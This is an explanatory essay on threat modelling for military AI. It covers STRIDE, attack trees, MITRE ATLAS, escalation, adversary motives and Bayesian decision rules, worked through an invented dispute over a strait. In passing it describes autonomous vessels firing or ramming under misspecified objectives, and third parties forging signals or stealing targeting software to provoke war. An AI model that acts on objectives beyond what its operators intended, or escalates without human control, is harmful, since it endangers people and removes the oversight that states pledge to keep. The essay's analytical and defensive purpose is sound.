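# Threat models for military AI with several operators and mixed aims

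## What is a threat model for a military AI system, and who are the parties in it?

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause harm through or to a system, with what goals, abilities and access, and by which paths. Software engineers use threat models to find a product's weak points before attackers do, and armed forces have adopted the practice. For military AI, the threat model has to cover harm that no attacker caused as well as break-ins. An armed drone might hit the wrong ship because someone forged its position data, but it might also do so with every part working as built, and the damage to the ship would be the same.

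A machine decision system is software that recommends or makes military decisions. Its uses range from selecting targets to advising national leaders. Its operator is the state, armed force or other party that fields it and sets its objective. The objective is what the system is told or trained to achieve, and it may differ from what the operator wants.

### The parts, and the steps of building one

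A full threat model lists what is worth protecting, who might harm it, that party's aims, capabilities and access, the path the harm would take, the consequence, and the analyst's assumptions. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software developers, recommends including much the same in each entry: the actor, the preconditions, what the actor does, and the result for the assets and their users.

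National security analysts often express risk as a product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the usual form, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat = intent × capability. Threat is therefore zero if either intent or capability is missing, so a neighbour with a large fleet but no wish to use it poses no threat. The Federation warns against reading the formula as a literal equation, because the factors move together. Adversaries adapt to defences, so a measure that lowers vulnerability can raise threat. In *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, written for MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart rate attackers by capability, intent and targeting. They note that many adversaries show a mixture of levels.

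An invented case illustrates the steps, and later calculations will reuse it. States A and B both claim a strait, and each patrols it with autonomous vessels, which are uncrewed boats that can follow other ships and respond to them. State C watches but runs no vessels there. Navies are already moving in this direction. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes uncrewed surface vessels as a way for the US Navy to extend its reach into contested areas without putting sailors at risk.

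Suppose an analyst in A's defence ministry has to model the threats around A's fleet. Following Microsoft's sequence, she first writes down what the vessels are for, who gives them orders and what A stands to lose. These assets are the boats, control of the strait, the secrecy of the patrol routes, and peace with B, which an engineer might leave out. Next she maps how data flows between sensors, vessels, satellites and headquarters, and marks the trust boundaries, the lines across which A should not accept a message without checking it. She then works with colleagues from different backgrounds to find what could go wrong. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 2* advises starting with as many routes to the critical assets as the team can think of, so that the catalogue includes possible attacks nobody has yet seen. Finally, the team decides on countermeasures, which someone has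 to own and test.

The analyst needs a separate step for writing down her assumptions, because nobody will check them otherwise. Microsoft's examples include "all authenticated users have benign intent" and that borrowed software contains no malicious code. Her list would be longer and more political. It would include the assumptions that B's vessels will give way when A's hold course, that B can tell a patrol from a blockade, and that C has no reason to interfere.

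### What the civilian methods record

Three aids dominate this kind of work, and each fills in a different part of the model.

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of attack, named for their initials: spoofing (a false claim of identity), tampering (unauthorised change to data), repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The analyst takes each element of the data-flow diagram and asks which of the six could happen to it. For A's fleet, a forged identification signal is spoofing, an altered chart of permitted waters is tampering, and jamming is denial of service. Microsoft recommends the list to beginners but cautions that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. The list also doesn't cover a case where A's vessel rams one of B's because its objective rewards keeping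 B out whatever the consequences, since that involves none of the six attacks.

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) models threats from the attacker's side, with the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches. To open a safe, for example, an attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination or cut the door. These are alternatives, so they join at an OR node. Overhearing the combination requires both listening in and getting the owner to say it aloud, so these two steps join at an AND node. The analyst then gives each leaf a value, such as a cost, and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way in without special equipment is to bribe an employee for $20,000. If the owner pays the employee more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest way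 in becomes a threat, at $60,000.

The method is precise about paths and needs the attacker as an input. Schneier says so himself: the tree is useful only together with knowledge of the attacker's skill, access, money and aversion to risk, and each goal needs its own tree. If A's analyst cannot tell whether C would like to disable a vessel, capture one or provoke it into firing, she has three trees and no rule for weighing them. (One remedy is to give probabilities to several adversary types, possible versions of an adversary that differ in goals and abilities.)

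ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE (2023), describes the tactics (what attackers are trying to achieve at a given stage) and techniques (how they do it) used against AI systems, along with countermeasures and case studies. It draws on real incidents and on demonstrations by security teams. In one case, an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with wider coverage of AI agents that act with little supervision. It also describes a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. ATLAS is strong evidence of which attacks are feasible, but the companies that supported the project are mostly banks, software firms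 and security firms, so it probably covers less of what a hostile navy would try.

*Toward Better Use of Cyber Threat Models in Defence Environments*, by Johnson and Karafili of the University of Southampton, examines how well civilian methods carry over to defence. It compares STRIDE, OCTAVE and the Cyber Kill Chain with TEPIDOIL, the British Ministry of Defence's list of eight components that a military capability needs. OCTAVE starts from an organisation's most important assets and identifies what could compromise them. The Cyber Kill Chain divides an attack into seven phases. In the table, "yes" means that the method captures threats to the component by default, "partly" that it does so only if the analyst thinks to ask, and "no" that it typically misses them.

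| Component | STRIDE | OCTAVE | Cyber Kill Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | partly | partly | no |
| Equipment | partly | partly | yes |
| Personnel | no | partly | partly |
| Information | yes | yes | yes |
| Doctrine and concepts | partly | partly | no |
| Organisation | no | yes | no |
| Infrastructure | partly | partly | yes |
| Logistics | no | partly | partly |

Only information gets full coverage from all three methods. STRIDE, for instance, can register an attack that takes a training platform offline, but it doesn't prompt the analyst to ask whether the crews' skills are fading. Similarly, an analyst can treat a doctrine manual as an asset that someone might steal or alter, but none of the methods includes a check by default on whether the doctrine is sound. This gap is serious for machine decision systems because the rules on when a vessel may fire are doctrine.

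Johnson and Karafili propose a four-phase wrapper for threat-modelling methods. Analysts define the capability and its unacceptable outcomes, list the assets behind it across all eight components, run a method such as STRIDE on each asset, and trace every failure back up to the capability. Johnson and Karafili apply the wrapper to a conceptual case in which soldiers track a supply drone with a phone app. A stolen password or jammed telemetry leads, step by step, to disclosed deliveries or soldiers' deaths. The wrapped methods score "yes" on all eight components, as expected, since the wrapper tells analysts to examine all eight. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they have yet to collect feedback from defence users. They did not examine attack trees or ATLAS.

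I agree with this account of the problem, but I think the solution is incomplete because all eight components belong to the defender. A broader list of things that can fail doesn't show who would want them to fail, or why.

### Weapons, advisers and sensors

The paths to harm also depend on what the software does. The Belfer Center defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without real-time human supervision. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* (March 2026) describes drones that fly in coordinated swarms and can carry out an attack after losing the link to their operator. These drones, developed as the war in Ukraine turned into drone-to-drone combat, are a partial example, because a person may have chosen the target but no one can call off the attack once the link is lost.

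Decision support systems supply options, target lists or assessments and leave the action to people. The best-known current example is the pairing of Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, with Maven, a US military data and targeting system. Computer Weekly, relying partly on the Washington Post, reports that American planners use the pair daily across most parts of the military and used it in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Military sources credited AI with turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Such accounts are better evidence that the military used the tool than of how much difference it made. General-purpose models are also spreading through ordinary staff work. One example, cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), is GenAI.mil, a platform the US Department of War launched in December 2025.

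Advice from an AI system can come close to a decision. Israel's Lavender system suggests targets from intelligence data, and people approve them. According to Computer Weekly, two sources told the Washington Post that at the start of the Gaza war the army stopped requiring two pieces of human-delivered intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. With fewer checks like this, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can have a greater effect.

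Warning and intelligence systems report what others are doing. The Belfer Center describes how Ukraine used MetaConstellation, a tool from the US company Palantir, to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence and locate Russian troops, notably before the liberation of Kherson. These systems neither fire nor recommend firing, but they are less safe than that suggests because decision-makers receive their errors as facts. The categories also overlap. Maven began in 2017 as a tool for recognising objects in surveillance data and now supports campaign planning.

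Governments have tried to draw a line between machine and human decisions about nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, compares the statements, whose wording varies a good deal. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which on its face covers some advisory and warning software. India's statement of February 2026 covers only the decisions themselves. Russia speaks of a "decisive role" for human judgement and opposes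 putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements. Pakistan's statement supports the principle of human control and urges nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

Under the US definition that the Association cites, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs a human to select and authorise each target, and "on the loop" if the human can only step in to stop it. No agreed definition exists for nuclear operations, and the Association finds no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle into effect. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) adds that states have yet to say which specific actions must remain under human oversight. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration*, a working promise would need, at a minimum, leaders who know when a machine produced an assessment,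 can challenge it, and have the authority and time to set it aside. For a threat model, the pledges are a reason to doubt that any of the seven would knowingly hand the launch decision to software, but they are weak evidence about everything that happens before that decision, and they do not cover A's patrol boats.

### Who the parties are

"Several parties" can mean three different situations, and the trust boundary runs in a different place in each.

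Rivals field opposed systems. A's fleet faces B's, each state is the adversary in the other's threat model, and the boundary encloses the whole fleet. Here A's analyst has to model her own side as a threat from B's point of view, which a bank's analyst never does.

Allies link their systems. If A shared a sensor picture with a friendly navy and that navy misidentified a ship, A could repeat the mistake without anyone having hostile intent. The boundary now lies across a channel that both sides want open. Maven could plausibly have this problem, since the Belfer Center reports that it has become a flagship element of NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme while the US military runs its own operations on it.

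The third parties are suppliers, insiders, armed groups and State C. Suppliers are the newest of these. The Belfer Center argues that national security increasingly depends on the business decisions and ethical standards of a few technology firms. For example, on 27 February 2026 Anthropic barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier can therefore change what an operator can do without having any hostile aim. Insiders already hold valid credentials, so a boundary drawn around the system does not keep them out. Armed groups can download capable open models and, as Computer Weekly notes, build autonomous drones from code found online and hobbyist computers. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that analysts can no longer assume a small number of rational, unitary state adversaries, and this holds even in a strait with two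 fleets.

### Three ways a crisis can grow

The most important consequence for this kind of threat model to track is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Escalation is deliberate if someone intends it, as when A orders its vessels to fire on B's to drive them out. It is inadvertent if it results from an intended act whose effect the decision-maker misjudged. For example, A moves its fleet across B's supply route as a show of presence, and B mistakes the move for a blockade and opens fire. Escalation is accidental if it results from an act that nobody in authority intended, as when one of A's vessels mistakes a B patrol boat for an incoming attack and shoots.

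Machines make inadvertent and accidental escalation harder to tell apart. A's admiral authorised the vessel to shoot under certain conditions, but it may be unclear whether he intended a particular shot. A workable rule is to ask what he meant to permit. The escalation is inadvertent if he had that kind of shot in mind but misjudged how B would take it, and accidental if the vessel fired in a situation he never meant the permission to cover. Advisory software mostly leads to inadvertent escalation, because a leader who acts on a bad forecast still means to act. A false alarm from a warning system usually does too, because the leader attacks deliberately in the mistaken belief that he is responding to an attack.

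The label also depends on whose intention the analyst considers. Suppose C forges a signal that makes B's boat look like an incoming attack, and A's vessel fires. The escalation is accidental for A and B but deliberate on C's part.

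## What might an adversary want, and why are its aims hard to read?

A's analyst can photograph B's vessels, but she has to infer what B wants. If she gets it wrong, A may choose a measure that would calm a different kind of adversary but encourages B.

### Fear and greed

The best-known account of this problem is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). His spiral model describes two states that mainly want to be safe. Each arms as a precaution, the other mistakes this for hostility and arms in reply, and both end up in more danger. His deterrence model describes a state that wants to expand and doubts whether anyone will fight to stop it. Each concession strengthens that doubt, until the state demands something the others will fight for.

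According to a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare, the spiral and deterrence models both describe a government that wrongly expects its policy to make the other side comply. In the spiral model it threatens a frightened state, and in the deterrence model it appeases an ambitious one. Sometimes threats and concessions both work and sometimes neither does, but often one works while the other makes matters worse. If B is afraid of A, extra patrols will confirm its fear and a partial withdrawal may calm it, but if B wants the strait, the withdrawal encourages it to move in.

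adambrown.info's *Jervis war and misperception*, a set of reading notes on a later essay by Jervis, pairs the spiral with the First World War and deterrence with the Second. The pairing with the Second World War is easy to accept. Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938, and German troops were in Prague within six months. The earlier war is a harder case. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, quote the strategist Fred Iklé's view that each power mobilised in 1914 mainly for fear that its enemy would strike first. They also cite the historian Fritz Fischer, who argued that Germany had aims of territorial and commercial expansion in both wars, and they take the debate that followed as a sign of how hard it is to discern motives. Historians can read the German archives. A's analyst may have a week and some satellite images.

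Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, who developed Jervis's ideas, sort states by what they want. A greedy state would expand even if nobody threatened it, while a security-seeking state would be content with what it has if it felt safe. The analyst can therefore distinguish a seizer, which will use force to take territory or another prize, from a security-seeker, which arms or attacks because it fears attack. Glaser also allows for states that are both greedy and insecure.

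One way for a security-seeker to prove what it is would be to send a costly signal, an act that a seizer would be unwilling to copy. Baliga and Sjöström credit this idea to Kydd. For example, B could move its vessels out of the strait's narrowest stretch, where a seizer would need them. Such signals are harder to send by changing software. A can confirm by satellite that a boat has left, but it cannot see B rewrite the boat's objective, and B could reverse the change overnight.

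The two models also leave gaps. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral. He distinguishes three types with different causes and solutions, so an analyst who is sure she faces a spiral still has to find out which type it is. Jervis explains in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) that deterrence can misfire when the two sides disagree about how much a threat would hurt or how likely it is to be carried out. Occasionally, one side welcomes what the other intends as punishment. For example, a threat to sink B's uncrewed boats might please a faction in B that wants a pretext for war.

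Both types have reasons to interfere with A's machines. A security-seeker that fears a first strike would set its own vessels to fire early and try to hide them from A's targeting software. A seizer would want A's warning system to react late, so that A's leaders would learn of an attack only when it was nearly over.

### Small seizures

Many states that seize territory want only a small gain. In a fait accompli, a state takes what it wants at once and leaves its opponent to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war. Russia did this when it occupied and annexed Crimea without first demanding the territory from Ukraine under threat of attack.

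In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, counts 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, against only 13 publicly declared threats that led another state to cede territory. The count excludes private threats, and it covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often either method fails. It is still good evidence that an analyst who waits for an ultimatum will miss most seizures.

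Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then occupied large territories. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) finds that they now more often take a small area and try to avoid war, and that they increasingly choose places with few people and no garrison. This approach still risks war. Frederick the Great apparently expected no war when he invaded Austrian Silesia in 1740, but hard fighting followed. Altman's newer data cover 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, and according to New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* (2026), they show that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

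Altman judges in slides for NSI (2018) that a miscalculated fait accompli is probably the most likely route to war with Russia or China. An article in War on the Rocks objects to how defence planners use the term, because most of the Baltic and Taiwan scenarios that worry them involve conquering whole states, which has been very rare since the Second World War. The objection matters for A because a fleet built to stop an invasion may do little to stop twenty men landing on an islet.

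Altman often favors a tripwire as the remedy, meaning a small force that an attacker would have to fight, which would make it hard for the defender's government to stay out. He cites West Berlin as a precedent. He warns that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation, and even a fait accompli. Uncrewed vessels may not work as tripwires, since sinking one kills nobody and A's government could choose not to respond. An adversary planning a seizure would therefore look for places that only A's machines guard.

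### Waiting for an opening

An opportunist attacks only when circumstances make success likely enough. Italy declared war on France on 10 June 1940, after German armies had broken through the French defences. A few months earlier, Italy's restraint might have looked like a settled preference for peace.

American planners worry about this mainly as a problem of fighting two wars at once. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* warns that during a large US confrontation with one adversary, others might "seek to take advantage of this scenario". It concludes that US forces, including nuclear forces, must be able to deter and defeat these others at the same time. The *National Defense Strategy* of January 2026 calls this the "simultaneity problem" and covers both opponents that coordinate and those that act opportunistically. Its main answer is for allies to spend more and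 take the lead in their own regions.

That answer may not be enough. A bipartisan commission warned in July 2024 that the United States was unprepared for a war across several theatres, according to Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026). Montgomery, in *Simultaneity*, reads the 2026 strategy as an admission that the country cannot realistically plan to fight two major wars at once, and as a decision to accept risk in Europe and the Middle East. These documents show what planners fear, but they contain little evidence about how often opportunists strike.

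Coordination and opportunism also produce different warning signs. Two states that coordinate have to communicate, and someone may intercept their messages. An opportunist only needs to learn that its target is in trouble, so there may be no such messages to intercept.

An opportunist would collect more information about a military AI system, and more access to it, than it used. It might map the fleet's communications, copy its software or gain access to a supplier, and then do nothing further with them until A was fighting elsewhere. It might also use its own decision support software to watch for a drop in A's patrols. Ten quiet years would give A's analyst only weak evidence that such a state is harmless if it had no good opportunity to act in that time.

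### Making others fight

A provoker is a third party that gains if two others fight. Baliga and Sjöström model a similar case in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. They begin with Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada, and ask how a mere gesture can push two sides into conflict when everyone knows what the person making it wants.

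In the model, A and B choose at the same moment between an aggressive act and a peaceful one. A's payoffs are these, and B's have the same form:

| | B is aggressive | B is peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| A is aggressive | −c | μ − c |
| A is peaceful | −d | 0 |

The cost of aggression to A is c, which B does not know. The gain from being aggressive towards a peaceful opponent is μ, and the loss from being peaceful towards an aggressive one is d. If A believes that B will be aggressive with probability p, then aggression beats peace for A by

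μ − c + (d − μ)p.

When d is larger than μ, this amount rises with p, so fear makes each side more aggressive. With the invented values μ = 2 and d = 6, the amount for an A with a cost of 5 is 4p − 3, so A stays peaceful unless it thinks B is more than 75% likely to be aggressive.

The next version of the model adds a provocateur who benefits whenever A is aggressive. The provocateur knows A's cost and can only send a public message. In equilibrium, it sends one only when A is a "weak moderate", a type that would stay peaceful without the message but turns aggressive if it expects B to. B understands this, so the message makes B very likely to act aggressively. A expects this and acts aggressively too. If the message raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, A's advantage from aggression rises from −1 to +0.6.

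Silence also does damage, because B infers from it that A is not a weak moderate. That removes some of the peaceful possibilities and makes B more aggressive than it would be without the provocateur. Every type of A and B, including A's most hawkish type, would be better off if the provocateur did not exist.

The two sides could try to ignore the message. David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorism fails if its targets refuse to react as the terrorists want. Baliga and Sjöström reply that neither side gains by being the only one to ignore a provocation. Both might do better if they agreed to ignore it, but they may not trust each other to keep the agreement, and a side that does nothing can look weak. The result depends on d being larger than μ. If μ is larger, each side backs down when it expects aggression, and a hawkish provocateur cannot manipulate them. A provocateur that is unsure of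 A's type can also fail, leaving A peaceful while B turns aggressive.

State C in the strait resembles this provocateur, except that the model's provocateur would like B to stay peaceful. Angering B therefore harms the provocateur, and B can learn something from its willingness to accept that harm. If C wanted both sides to fight, it would send the message every time and B would learn nothing. C would need deception, such as a false radar track or a sunken boat with evidence pointing to B. Machines could help C, because the provocateur's advantage in the model is that it knows A's type, and a stolen copy of A's software might show C exactly what makes a vessel fire.

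Cold War strategists feared catalytic war, in which a third country starts a nuclear war between two others, perhaps by exploding a weapon that each would blame on the other. This has never happened, so the case for it rests on reasoning. However, President de Klerk said in 1993 that South Africa had a related strategy. In an emergency, it planned to reveal its nuclear capability to a major power such as the United States, hoping to persuade that power to intervene. The possibility of catalytic war means that a warning system can detect an explosion correctly and still fail if its software identifies the wrong attacker.

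### Several aims in one government

It can be misleading to assign a state a single aim. An Indian analyst who did so for Pakistan in the 2000s would have been wrong about either the president or the ISI, the country's intelligence agency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Musharraf sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militant groups at home. In December, according to Baliga and Sjöström, militants sponsored by the ISI attacked the Indian Parliament. India mobilised, and Musharraf moved his troops to the Indian border. The Mumbai attack of November 2008 came when President Zardari wanted better relations with India. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that conflict served the militants partly because it relieved the pressure on them.

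Armed services can have private reasons too. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the material or ethnic value of disputed land largely fails to explain why states have seized small areas since 1945. They propose that people often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that the motive often lies in military careers. A dissertation, *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, instead links seizures to domestic turbulence and a leader's risk of overthrow. Its cases include the Falkland Islands dispute of 1982. Both explanations could be true of the same seizure.

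Local commanders may not share their government's caution. In the 1750s, Britain and France built forts in the Ohio River Valley to support their claims, and unforeseen local decisions led to a war that neither government had wanted. An adversary's allies may also have their own aims. In July 1914, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary, whose immediate quarrel was with Serbia. In *Misperception and the Causes of War*, Levy (1983) treats misreading the intentions of third states as a problem alongside misreading the adversary's.

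When a state uses a machine decision system, its adversary may not know which office wrote the system's objective. Suppose B's president wants calm, but an ambitious admiral sets B's vessels to hold their course whenever A's vessels approach. A would see B's fleet behave like a seizer's on every patrol, because the software repeats the admiral's choice until someone changes it.

### One act, five explanations

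Suppose the sensors on one of A's vessels stop working for forty minutes, and A's engineers conclude that someone jammed them. Any of the aims above could explain the jamming.

| Who might have done it | Purpose of the jamming | What A might see afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B, as a seizer | Cover a landing on a disputed islet | Troops on the islet |
| B, as a security-seeker | Hide its own boats from A's targeting | Jamming that stops when A's vessels move away |
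| B, as an opportunist | Learn how A responds, for later use | Nothing, possibly for years |
| C, as a provoker | Make A blame B | Evidence against B that appears suspiciously fast |
| An officer in B's navy | Impress superiors | Confusion in B's capital |

The explanations differ in the last column, but that evidence takes hours, days or years to arrive. The vessel has to do something during the forty minutes, so whoever wrote its rules for a loss of sensors has already guessed at the jammer's aim, perhaps without realising it.

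### Planning against the worst aim

One response is to assume the worst. Hobbes gave the classic reason: the wicked may be fewer than the righteous, but "because we cannot distinguish them, there is a necessity of suspecting". Mistaken trust is also worse than needless preparation, because A may lose the strait if it trusts a seizer, but only wastes money if it prepares for one and B turns out to be harmless. And B's aims could change with its next government, before A could build a fleet.

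A's preparations do more harm than wasting money, because B reacts to them. Baliga and Sjöström use the term Hobbesian trap for security-seekers who attack because they fear that the other side will attack first. The earlier game shows how this fear spreads. We again use μ = 2 and d = 6, and we assume that each side's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. A side is aggressive if its cost is below 2 + 4p.

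- With no fear at all (p = 0), only sides with costs below 2 are aggressive, which is a quarter of them.
- If each side knows that at least a quarter of possible opponents are aggressive, the threshold rises to 3, which raises the share to 37.5%, which raises the threshold again. The process settles at a threshold of 4, with half of all sides aggressive.
- If each side plans against the worst and sets p = 1, the threshold is 6 and three-quarters are aggressive. The chance that both are aggressive is then 56%, compared with 25% at the previous step.

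The numbers are invented, but the direction of the result follows from d being larger than μ, as it is when striking first brings a large advantage. If μ were larger than d, expecting the worst would make each side more cautious. This is close to Jervis's choice between the two models. It suggests asking whether the technology in the strait favors whoever fires first, which A's analyst can investigate without knowing anyone's intentions.

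With several adversaries, there may also be no single worst aim to plan against. Letting A's vessels fire when someone jams them would help against B if B's aim is seizure, but it would also let C start a war by using a jammer. Receivers that resist jamming would help A against both B and C, and would give B little reason for alarm.

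## How can a threat model represent goals that are uncertain, mixed or opportunistic?

If A's analyst doesn't know why her vessel was jammed, she can list the possible adversary types, give each a probability, and look for the rule that gives A the smallest average loss across the list. Game theorists have worked this way since the 1960s. Their original version assumes that all sides share certain beliefs and reason perfectly. Those are strong assumptions about two rival navies, and later methods drop one or the other.

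### Types and Bayes' rule

The economist John Harsanyi introduced types to deal with a regress. What A should do depends on what it thinks B wants, but also on what A thinks B thinks A wants, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, replaced this chain with an imaginary lottery. Before play starts, chance gives every player a type, which covers its payoffs, its resources and what it knows about the others. Each player sees its own type and knows the odds of the lottery, but doesn't see what the others drew. If A has type s, its belief that B has type t is

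P(t | s) = P(s, t) / P(s),

where P(s, t) is the chance that the lottery gives A type s and B type t. Both sides work from the same P, so nobody has to guess at a further layer of guesses.

A type can describe what an opponent is able to do as well as what it wants. In Harsanyi's military example, an army doesn't know how many guns its enemy has. The army can model the enemy as if every option were open to it, and treat the uncertainty as being about the enemy's payoffs. An enemy without the guns is then modelled as having such a low payoff from firing them that it never does. A's analyst can treat uncertainty about whether B can jam satellites in the same way.

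Mixed goals need more care, because the phrase covers two situations. A may be unsure whether B is a seizer or a security-seeker, in which case it uses two types with a probability for each. Or B may want the islet and also fear attack, like the greedy and insecure states that Glaser allows for. That B is a single type with a payoff such as

u = w × (value of the islet) + (1 − w) × (value of being safe),

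where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight B puts on the prize. Evidence can settle which of two types A faces, but it can't turn a B that wants both things into a B that wants one, so A may have to deter and reassure it at the same time. If offices within B disagree, as Pakistan's president and the ISI did, the analyst can model them as separate players or give a probability to each office controlling the vessels on a given day.

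When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule revises the probabilities:

P(type | evidence) = P(evidence | type) × P(type) / P(evidence),

where P(evidence) is the sum of P(evidence | type) × P(type) over all the types. The analyst therefore needs a list of types, the payoffs of each, a starting probability for each (the prior), and the chance of seeing the evidence if a given type is the true one (the likelihood).

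The weak point is the assumption that all players share the same lottery, or common prior. Harsanyi's sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, distinguishes consistent games, in which everyone's beliefs follow from one basic distribution, from inconsistent games, in which no such distribution exists. Two navies with different views of how often states like theirs turn aggressive may well be in an inconsistent game. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call the common prior a strict and unrealistic assumption. Without it, A's analyst can still assign her own probabilities to the types and use them to make A's decision, but she can no longer assume that B is solving the same game.

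### A decision for the strait

Suppose A has to choose what its vessels do when they appear to be under fire. With automatic return of fire, a vessel shoots back at once. With delayed return of fire, it withdraws and reports, and an officer decides whether to shoot back. The table gives invented figures for A's losses, in arbitrary units.

| | Seizer | Security-seeker | Provoker |
|---|---|---|---|
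| Automatic | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Delayed | 60 | 10 | 15 |

Delay is dangerous for A if the adversary wants to seize territory, because it can use the time to land troops. If the adversary instead wants to provoke A into shooting, the greater danger is automatic fire.

To find the expected loss of a rule, the analyst multiplies its loss against each type by that type's probability and adds the results. If the three types have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, automatic fire has the lower expected loss, at 14 + 8 + 8 = 30 against 42 + 2 + 1.5 = 45.5 for delay. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, delay has the lower expected loss, at 24 + 4 + 3 = 31 against 8 + 16 + 16 = 40 for automatic fire. Two officers could therefore agree on every loss in the table and still want opposite rules, because one thinks the adversary is probably a seizer and the other does not.

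An analyst who refuses to give any probabilities can use minimax regret. A rule's regret against a type is how much more it loses than the best rule against that type. Automatic fire has no regret against a seizer, 30 against a security-seeker and 65 against a provoker. Delay has a regret of 40 against a seizer and none against the other two. The analyst chooses the rule whose largest regret is smallest, which here is delay, with a largest regret of 40 compared with 65 for automatic fire.

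This rule is a reasonable tie-breaker but a poor substitute for judgement. It would still pick delay if the analyst were 95% sure of a seizer, even though delay would then have more than twice the expected loss of automatic fire. The result also depends on who is on the list. Without the provoker, the largest regrets are 30 for automatic fire and 40 for delay, so the rule would favour automatic fire. An analyst who avoids probabilities therefore still has to decide whether the provoker belongs in the table.

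Now suppose that she holds the second set of probabilities and someone jams a vessel. She judges that jamming of this kind would occur with probability 0.6 if the adversary is a seizer, 0.5 if it is a security-seeker and 0.7 if it is a provoker. Bayes' rule gives

| | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Security-seeker | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
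| Provoker | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The revised probabilities are the products divided by their sum, 0.58. The incident has barely changed her belief, and delay remains the better rule. Even an alarming event can provide almost no evidence about motive when, as here, all three types had good reasons to jam. Troops on the islet would be much stronger evidence. If she gave that event a likelihood of 0.9 for a seizer and 0.05 for each of the other two types, the probability of a seizer would rise from 0.4 to 0.92, but this evidence would come too late to prevent the seizure.

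Repeated incidents can mislead the analyst. If A's vessels suffer ten such incidents and she treats them as independent, the same likelihoods raise the probability of the provoker from 0.2 to 0.67. That large shift depends entirely on the differences between 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and she could not justify those figures to within 0.1. If one jammer caused all ten incidents, they are also closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

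### Adversaries that study the defence

Each loss in the table contains a guess about how the adversary would behave under that rule. C has little reason to stage an attack if A's vessels never shoot back at once. A Stackelberg game brings this guess into the open. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower observes it and chooses its best reply. In the Bayesian version the leader doesn't know the follower's type. It chooses probabilities x₁, x₂ and so on for its possible actions to maximise

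Σₗ pₗ Σᵢ xᵢ Rₗ(i, jₗ),

where pₗ is the probability of type l, jₗ is that type's best reply to x, and Rₗ(i, jₗ) is the leader's payoff when it takes action i and the type replies with jₗ.

Commitment can be worth a lot. Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, illustrate it with this game, in which the leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff first:

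| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects top and plays left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 3. Publicly committing to a coin toss between the rows is better still, because the follower again plays right and the leader averages 3.5.

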